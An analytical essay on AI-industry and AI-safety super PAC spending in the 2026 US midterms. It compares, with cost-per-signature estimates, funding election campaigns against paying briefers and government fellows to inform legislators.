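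A third group, Guardrails Alliance, was founded in June to oppose candidates close to the AI industry. It spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who lost to another Democrat, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Both networks spent most heavily in the primaries. Sledge counted $50.7 million in primary spending by late October, including $21.3 million for or against Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races, partly because AI had become unpopular. By Election Day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to The Next Web's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*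 (2026).

### Did the money decide any races?

Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. But these figures mostly reflect which races each group chose. If a hypothetical group backed 40 candidates who each had a 98% chance of winning and eight who each had a 50% chance, about 43 would win even if its advertisements persuaded nobody. Leading the Future favoured safe seats. In the Senate primaries in Louisiana and Oklahoma, it backed front-runners whom Trump had already endorsed, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*.

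In South Carolina, the same problem makes the spending look worse than it was. A group linked to Leading the Future began spending on Graham only in the last weeks of the campaign, when her seat was already in danger. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", and the connection may have hurt her. But Democrats also did well where AI groups spent little, including in statewide races in Texas. A fairer test would compare Graham with Republicans in similar states who received no AI money.

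The Bores race drew the most attention, and it is especially hard to interpret because the two sides' spending overlapped. Micah Lasher, who won by 39% to 35%, had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million to help him. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* cites prediction-market prices that gave Bores a 10% chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race and 31% the day before the vote. The attacks may have helped Bores by bringing him publicity and sympathetic donors, but they may also have cost him votes that Public First's advertisements then won back. Lasher campaigned for AI safeguards too, and said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from the AI companies.

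Research on campaigning gives some reason to doubt that late advertisements change many votes. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on contacting voters in US general elections and estimated an average effect of zero on whom people voted for. They added nine experiments of their own and got the same result. Persuasion worked better in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. Few of the experiments tested television advertising, which super PACs mostly buy, but the pattern supports the networks' decision to spend early.

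A group that wanted to know whether its spending helped candidates win could record each candidate's betting odds just before it started spending. If the candidates it backed at 60% odds won 60% of the time, the spending probably made little difference. The method needs many races, and it fails if bettors already expect the spending, because the odds will already reflect it. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), published in July, still offers the best available judgement for 2026, which is that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

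**Winners may also disappoint their backers.** Leading the Future spent over $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and Donalds then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails". The network also backed Obernolte in his primary. He has been a leading sponsor of the FRONTIER Act's independent audits, though the Act would also restrict state laws, as the network wants.

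Public First helped elect two new House members with clearer records on AI: Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote major state AI laws. They will bring knowledge that most members of Congress lack. However, both would probably have supported regulation without help from donors, and each one's state legislature has lost one of its best-informed members on AI.

### Frightening the legislators who remain

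A group can influence Congress without electing anyone, by making sitting legislators fear that they will be its next target. The best-known example is Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 it spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who had been hard on the industry. Brown lost, and legislators in both parties could see the risk of opposing the industry. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes an observer who thought that the AI groups, too, were mainly "sending a message to other candidates", because one new member of Congress would have little effect on AI law.

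Some groups say openly that they want other politicians to notice when they spend against a candidate. A super PAC for renewable energy spent $2 million to defeat Victoria Spartz, an Indiana Republican. Holzman reports in *Renewables Super PAC Takes a Victory Lap* that the group's leader, Tom Matzzie, hoped members who complained about it would "spread the word to other members of Congress".

A legislator who drops a bill after watching Bores lose is responding to an electoral threat and has learned nothing about AI. The decision might turn out well or badly, but it is no better by the process standard, and the legislator may return to the old position once the threat fades. By contrast, a legislator who changes position after learning that a bill's audits wouldn't work has a reason to keep the new position for as long as the audits stay the same.

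Deterrence appeals to donors because it's cheap. Leading the Future's $8.1 million against Bores comes to less than $19,000 for each of the 435 members of the House, if they all noticed. The few members who lead on a bill face the most risk. Suppose an attack would cut a member's chance of re-election by ten percentage points. A member who quietly votes for the bill and has a one-in-100 chance of becoming a target loses a tenth of a point on average. The bill's author, with a one-in-two chance, loses five points. Such a campaign could therefore leave nobody willing to write a bill that many members would vote for.

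There is little evidence yet that the 2026 spending had this effect. The earlier finding that House members don't moderate their overall record when their seats are at risk is weak evidence against it, but members could retreat on one new subject without noticeably changing their overall record. Researchers can't directly count the bills that legislators decided not to write, but they could compare how many AI bills come from members who face a primary and from members who are about to retire, before and after the Bores race.

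The attack also frightened people on the other side. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and the investor Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. In October Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, predicted that legislators would be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's spending, according to the syndicated article in NDTV Profit. Legislators who support an audit bill because they fear voters, or oppose it because they fear Leading the Future, are not better informed as a result.

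### The case against relying on elections

Safety advocates may worry that their opponents can raise more money. Fairshake spent $166 million in 2026, and another group that opposes AI regulation has pledged about $100 million, according to The Next Web (2026). The safety side has kept up so far, since Public First outspent Leading the Future in the midterms. But the safety side depends heavily on one AI company, Anthropic, which might give less to candidates who wanted a rule that threatened its business.

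Opponents of a law also need to win fewer races. Most laws need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, so 41 senators can block a bill. An extra million dollars therefore tends to be worth more to opponents than to supporters.

Partisanship may be the larger danger. Both networks support candidates from both parties, partly to avoid it. Yet several of the Republicans Public First supported lost, and many of the Democrats who won had campaigned against technology companies. In Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Representative Greg Casar calls on the new Democratic majority in the House to protect Americans from "AI billionaires". If Republicans come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, a briefing that would have persuaded them in 2025 may no longer persuade them in 2027. Organisations that want to inform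 both parties therefore have a reason to stay out of campaigns. But officials may not see the two kinds of work as separate if the same donors fund both, given that Burns lost an official post just for having worked at Anthropic.

The gains can also disappear at the next election. Rutinel's district in Colorado has elected a Democrat, a Republican and a Democrat in its three elections, and he must defend it in 2028. Biden's order shows how quickly a president's policy can be reversed, though a law would be harder to undo. Electing sympathetic members is therefore most useful if they can pass legislation before they lose their seats.

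Supporters of the electoral route reply that elections are the accountable way to change policy. Voters can remove a legislator who handles AI badly, but not a lobbyist, a donor-funded fellow or the leader of the Super Intelligence Force. Super PACs must also publicly disclose their donors, although some of those donors are nonprofits that keep their own sources secret. On this view, it would be odd for people who think AI is among the most important issues of the century to keep it out of elections.

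That is a strong argument when voters know what they are choosing. In New York's 12th district, they could compare two candidates who had both set out plans for AI. Elsewhere, the networks' advertisements usually avoided AI. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that Leading the Future told voters in Utah that McAdams had fought Trump's movement and voters in Texas that the Republican Chris Gober was a "MAGA warrior". Those voters may have been satisfied with their choice, but they gave neither man instructions about AI. The ballot measures on data centres gave much clearer instructions, because voters decided the question directly.

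## Comparing the two routes by reach, effect, duration and cost

The $15 million that Public First spent backing Alex Bores could have paid about 75 people to brief legislators or work in government offices as fellows for a year, assuming a full cost of $200,000 each. To choose between such options, an organisation has to estimate how many decisions each would change, how much those decisions matter and how long the change would last.

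For informing, multiply four numbers:

*officials reached × added chance that each acts differently × weight of the act × how long the change lasts*

For replacement, multiply these four:

*added chance of filling the post × weight of the decisions it controls × difference from whoever would otherwise hold it × years in the post*

Dividing each result by its cost gives the value per dollar. Because the terms multiply, a single term near zero makes the whole result small. In the Bores race, the term near zero was the difference between the candidates on AI. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored Bores's AI safety bill in New York (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) and promised to pursue the same AI agenda in Congress (Rogelberg, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026). Even a guaranteed win for Bores would probably have changed few votes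 on AI, though he might have done more than Lasher to write and promote bills.

### A briefer and a fellow for $200,000

Suppose an organisation has $200,000 for one year, enough for one briefer or one fellow. Horizon pays its standard fellows $130,000. We assume that recruitment, training and overheads add $70,000, and that a briefer also costs $200,000 in total.

Two organisations' records suggest that a briefer with other duties can hold about 35 to 40 meetings a year. ControlAI's three or so parliamentary staff in Britain held a little over 160 meetings in 16 months, or about 40 per person per year. The Center for AI Policy, which has since closed, lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. Its staff of about six held 406 meetings in just under two years, or roughly 35 per person per year, according to *Please Donate to CAIP* (2025) by its director, Jason Green-Lowe.

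At 40 meetings a year, each meeting costs $5,000. The Center's lobbying disclosures add up to $483,720 from late 2023, according to Legis1, or only about $1,200 per meeting. But the disclosures probably leave out much of its other work, such as events and research papers, so $5,000 is the safer estimate.

In Zelizer's experiment, each meeting covered four bills and raised the chance of a signature on each by 5.4 percentage points. If AI briefings worked equally well, 40 meetings would produce about 8.6 extra signatures (40 × 4 × 0.054). The comparison also assumes that each signature counts as one unit and lasts as long as the bill does.

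A fellow advises one legislator, who might consider 20 AI bills a year, assuming a typical load. To match the briefer on signatures alone, the fellow would have to change the legislator's decision on 43% of those bills. That is very unlikely, because even the largest swings in the politics of a Supreme Court justice's clerks changed only about two votes in every 100.

But fellows also help write bills. Suppose that getting a useful clause into a bill is worth 20 signatures. Outside groups can do this too. Green-Lowe reports that three congressional offices accepted the Center's edits to their bills, or about one accepted edit for every four person-years of work. None of those bills passed, which Green-Lowe blames on an unusually unproductive Congress. Green-Lowe reported the edits while asking for donations, and outsiders can't check them because the offices' names are confidential.

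On these numbers, a briefer's year of work is worth 8.6 signatures plus a quarter of a clause, or 13.6 signatures in total. To match that, a fellow would have to add 13.6 ÷ 20 = 0.68 clauses a year, or about two every three years, that the office would not have written without the fellow.

| Assumption changed | Clauses a fellow must add per year to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 0.68 |
| A clause is worth 5 signatures | 1.98 |
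| A clause is worth 100 signatures | 0.34 |
| A briefing adds 1 point per bill | 0.33 |
| A briefing adds 10 points per bill | 1.05 |
| Each meeting covers only one bill | 0.36 |
| A briefer holds 120 meetings a year, about ControlAI's pace in North America | 1.55 |
| $200,000 produces two to four years of extra staff work | 0.17 to 0.34 |

The last row uses a guess from *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025) by Eric Neyman, who writes about political donations. Neyman thinks every $500,000 to $1 million spent on fellowships might create one career in AI governance that would not otherwise have happened, and calls this guess "admittedly wild". If such a career lasts ten years, $200,000 would produce two to four years of work.

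The comparison between the two routes depends most on the value of adding a clause to a bill, partly because there is so little evidence about it. That value depends on what the bill lacks. If a well-written bill is ten votes short, an extra supporter is worth more than another clause. A clause is worth most in a bill that is almost certain to pass, such as the annual defence bill. Several congressional offices invited the Center to suggest AI safety measures for the defence and funding bills, and it sent 15 proposals.

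Nobody has measured how many clauses a fellow adds, so for now a reasonable person could choose either a briefer or a fellow.

The formulas also count every changed decision, including changes for the worse. An adviser who is right 60% of the time makes six improvements and four mistakes in every ten changes, a net gain of two. An adviser who is right 80% of the time has a net gain of six. Raising accuracy from 60% to 80% would therefore triple the benefit, as would tripling the number of meetings.

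### Four decisions to influence

**For a vote next month**, only informing officials is fast enough, unless a sympathetic person is already in place. A new Horizon fellow can spend two months finding an office to join. Briefings can decide only a close vote. Ten briefers at ControlAI's British pace could hold about 33 meetings in a month. If votes respond as signatures did in Zelizer's experiment, those meetings would change about two votes. The briefers should concentrate on undecided members and those whose colleagues tend to follow them.

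For **a ten-year regulatory programme**, permanent technical staff are the best option. If a fifth of briefed officials leave each year, about a third remain after five years and a tenth after ten. Regulators will also have to judge AI models and safety tests that don't exist yet, which no briefing today can cover. Specialists leave too, but an agency with a budget for specialist posts can refill them. Appointing a sympathetic head is less reliable, since the federal testing centre had three heads in four months.

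A law would make these posts more secure than an executive order would, which is Green-Lowe's main reason for lobbying Congress rather than the White House.

The case for replacement is strongest against **a firm opponent**, but replacement is expensive. Neyman estimated that each extra $105,000 given to Bores's campaign later in 2025 would raise his chance of winning by one percentage point. At that rate, turning a certain loss into a certain win would cost $10.5 million. If the new member spent a two-year term signing 40 AI bills that the opponent would have refused to sign, each signature would cost about $260,000, compared with about $23,000 for each signature the briefer obtained.

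Briefing the opponent on four bills at $5,000 a meeting would be cheaper than replacement if it raised the chance of a signature by more than half a percentage point per bill. It may have a smaller effect than that, because Zelizer's briefings had almost no effect on legislators who rarely agreed with a bill's sponsor. But replacement probably also costs more than this estimate, because Neyman's figure was for an open seat and sitting members usually win. If the opponent has just one vote out of 435, it is often better to work on other members instead, but an opponent who chairs the committee is much harder to ignore.

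**An undecided official** is the best case for informing. Replacing one gains less, because an undecided member might have supported half of the bills anyway, which would double the cost of each changed signature to more than $500,000. Informing would still fail if party leaders or donors, rather than ignorance, were holding the official back. Opponents can also brief undecided officials, and if they are equally persuasive, the two efforts may cancel out.

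### If advanced AI arrives soon

Many people in this debate expect AI to become far more powerful within a few years. Leicht writes in *The Flood* (2026), an essay on political spending, that "takeoff is happening now", where "takeoff" means a rapid acceleration in AI progress. Someone who agrees should count only the effects of each route that arrive within those few years.

The next regular congressional election is in November 2028, and its winners take office in January 2029. If the decisive choices come before then, that election can't change who makes them. A career in government would also be worth less, while a briefing that affects a vote this spring would keep its full value. For example, if there is an even chance that a ten-year career will matter for only its first two years, its expected useful length is six years.

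But short forecasts don't always favour informing officials. A president can appoint someone within weeks. In an emergency, officials may have time to consult only their existing colleagues, which makes specialists placed now more valuable. People who expect a crisis soon therefore have more reason to support immediate appointments, such as those made through Horizon's rapid response scheme, and less reason to support training people for later posts.

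### Published arguments about where the money should go

Green-Lowe's 2025 series on the forum LessWrong, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, estimates that the field has three researchers for every advocate and argues that this is backwards. Good ideas do not become law without someone to promote them. When there are few advocates to use new research, another researcher adds less than another advocate would. The series calls for funders to hire people with political experience, who would better recognise good advocacy.

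García Martínez agrees that advocacy urgently needs more resources, though she would not emphasize the ratio much. Both writers have an interest in this conclusion, since she briefs politicians for ControlAI and Green-Lowe's group was within 30 days of having to close when the series began.

The strongest evidence for informing officials is how little many of them know. Green-Lowe met congressional staff who had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe. Advocates can tell them this without further research, but research could improve what advocates say about remedies such as audits. If officials already accept the danger but doubt the remedy, a good study could help more than another hundred meetings.

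The series also doesn't settle whether to fund advocates or government staff, because it compares advocates with researchers. A fellow who reads a technical paper and explains it to a senator does some of what Green-Lowe wants from advocates.

The assessment by lgonza and a co-author concludes that funding ControlAI's work with lawmakers is probably among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Besides their ties to ControlAI, the main problem is that they give no budget. ControlAI collected about 31 signatures per year of staff time if we count only the three or so staff who did the parliamentary work, and 6 to 10 if we count all of its 9 to 15 employees, though many of them were working on other things. Neither figure can be compared with the 8.6 extra signatures in the example, because there was no comparison group to show how many of ControlAI's signatures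 were extra.

Neyman supports the case for technical staff and calls helping people prepare for AI safety jobs in the federal government one of the best options in AI policy. Founders Pledge reached a similar view of Horizon, although Founders Pledge had once received a grant from Horizon's first funder.

Even so, Neyman ranked electing Bores well above creating staff careers. Neyman had been impressed when they met and planned to give Bores the legal maximum of $7,000. Neyman thought Bores could have directed as much as $1 billion of federal spending to AI safety and had a 4% chance of later joining the cabinet. Among political donations, Neyman ranked those that build relationships with current members of Congress next, as perhaps a third to half as valuable as donating to Bores.

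The break-even method shows how much Neyman's ranking depends on Bores being exceptional. At $105,000 a point, $200,000 would have raised Bores's chance of winning by 1.9 points. To match the briefer's 13.6 signatures, his win would have to be worth about 36 clauses more than someone else's. That is 18 a year over one term, but fewer than four a year over a ten-year career in Congress. That difference might be realistic if the alternative were an opponent of AI regulation, but it is much less realistic when the alternative is Lasher.

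Neyman's price also can't apply to very large sums. Neyman expected money given in 2026 to be worth half as much as money given in 2025, which implies a price of about $210,000 per percentage point. At that price, Public First's $15 million would have added about 70 percentage points to Bores's chances. It clearly did not, partly because the other side was spending too.

Leicht thinks that getting politicians elected becomes so expensive that donors should first make politicians in as many political camps as possible care about an issue, before paying for elections. Leicht admits to a bias, having liked the June draft of the bill that became the FRONTIER Act while many safety groups opposed it. But the results of the Bores race support the advice.

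### How each route can help the other

The two routes together can achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a bill passes only if the committee chair schedules a vote and a majority then supports it. If the chance of a vote is 20% and the chance of a majority is then 30%, both invented figures, the bill has a 6% chance of passing. A new chair who raises the chance of a vote to 60% increases the bill's chance to 18%. Briefings that raise the chance of a majority to 60% increase it to 12%. Doing both increases it to 36%, a gain of 30 percentage points, compared with 18 for the two separate gains added together.

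Staff with technical training can also make briefings more useful. A fellow who understands safety tests can help an official assess what a company or safety group says, so the official does not have to take either at its word. Informed legislators can in turn create jobs for specialists. The Center's model law would have set up a small office to check private audits and block unsafe models, and given it special powers to recruit technical staff.

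Campaigns can inform candidates too. The Center endorsed two congressional candidates who promised to promote AI safety. One was Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican. According to Green-Lowe, Kean later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their security commitments, in language similar to the Center's candidate survey. Kean might have written anyway, but a questionnaire is a cheap way to get a future official to think about a subject.

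### When election spending gets in the way

Open election spending can make officials less willing to listen. Leicht describes an advertising campaign against Lori Trahan by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to Public First. The group objected to her draft bill's limits on state AI laws. Its advertisements left out the bill's safety rules and linked the limits on state laws to murders and school shootings. A group that runs such a campaign against a bill's author can't expect to be treated as a neutral adviser on the next version.

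The pressure may still have worked. Trahan's later rewrite leaves more room for strict state laws, though other critics had also asked for that. Leicht reports that the fight between the AI networks has also led congressional leaders to encourage members not to take a position on AI at all, and members who avoid the subject are difficult to brief.

An organisation can estimate what its reputation is worth. Ten briefers would produce about 86 extra signatures a year under the original assumptions. If the organisation's campaign spending made officials discount its advice by 20% (another assumption), it would lose about 17 of them. Replacing those signatures through elections, at $260,000 each, would cost about $4.5 million a year. An organisation that does little briefing has much less to lose, so election spending makes more sense for a group that does no other work.

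**Donating can also hurt a person's chances of getting a government job.** Political donations are public, and Neyman suspected that the Trump administration was rejecting some applicants because they had donated to Democrats. Neyman advised people with a realistic chance of a federal job, and no recent record of donating to Democrats, not to give to Bores if they would do the job much better than whoever would otherwise get it. For them, a small donation could do more harm by losing them the job than good by helping Bores win.

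Attacks can also strengthen their targets. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that heavy spending by rich donors may have galvanised the opposition in some races. The cryptocurrency industry spent heavily against Sherrod Brown in 2024 and spent $64 million trying to beat him again in 2026, but he won.

Leicht's remedy is many separate organisations, each with its own donors and political allies, so that a dispute involving one does not damage the rest. The argument against this is that a single large group can bargain harder and give politicians one clear request. The remedy also works only if the separation is real, because officials who find that the same few donors fund the briefer, the fellow and the attack advertisement will probably treat all three as one campaign.
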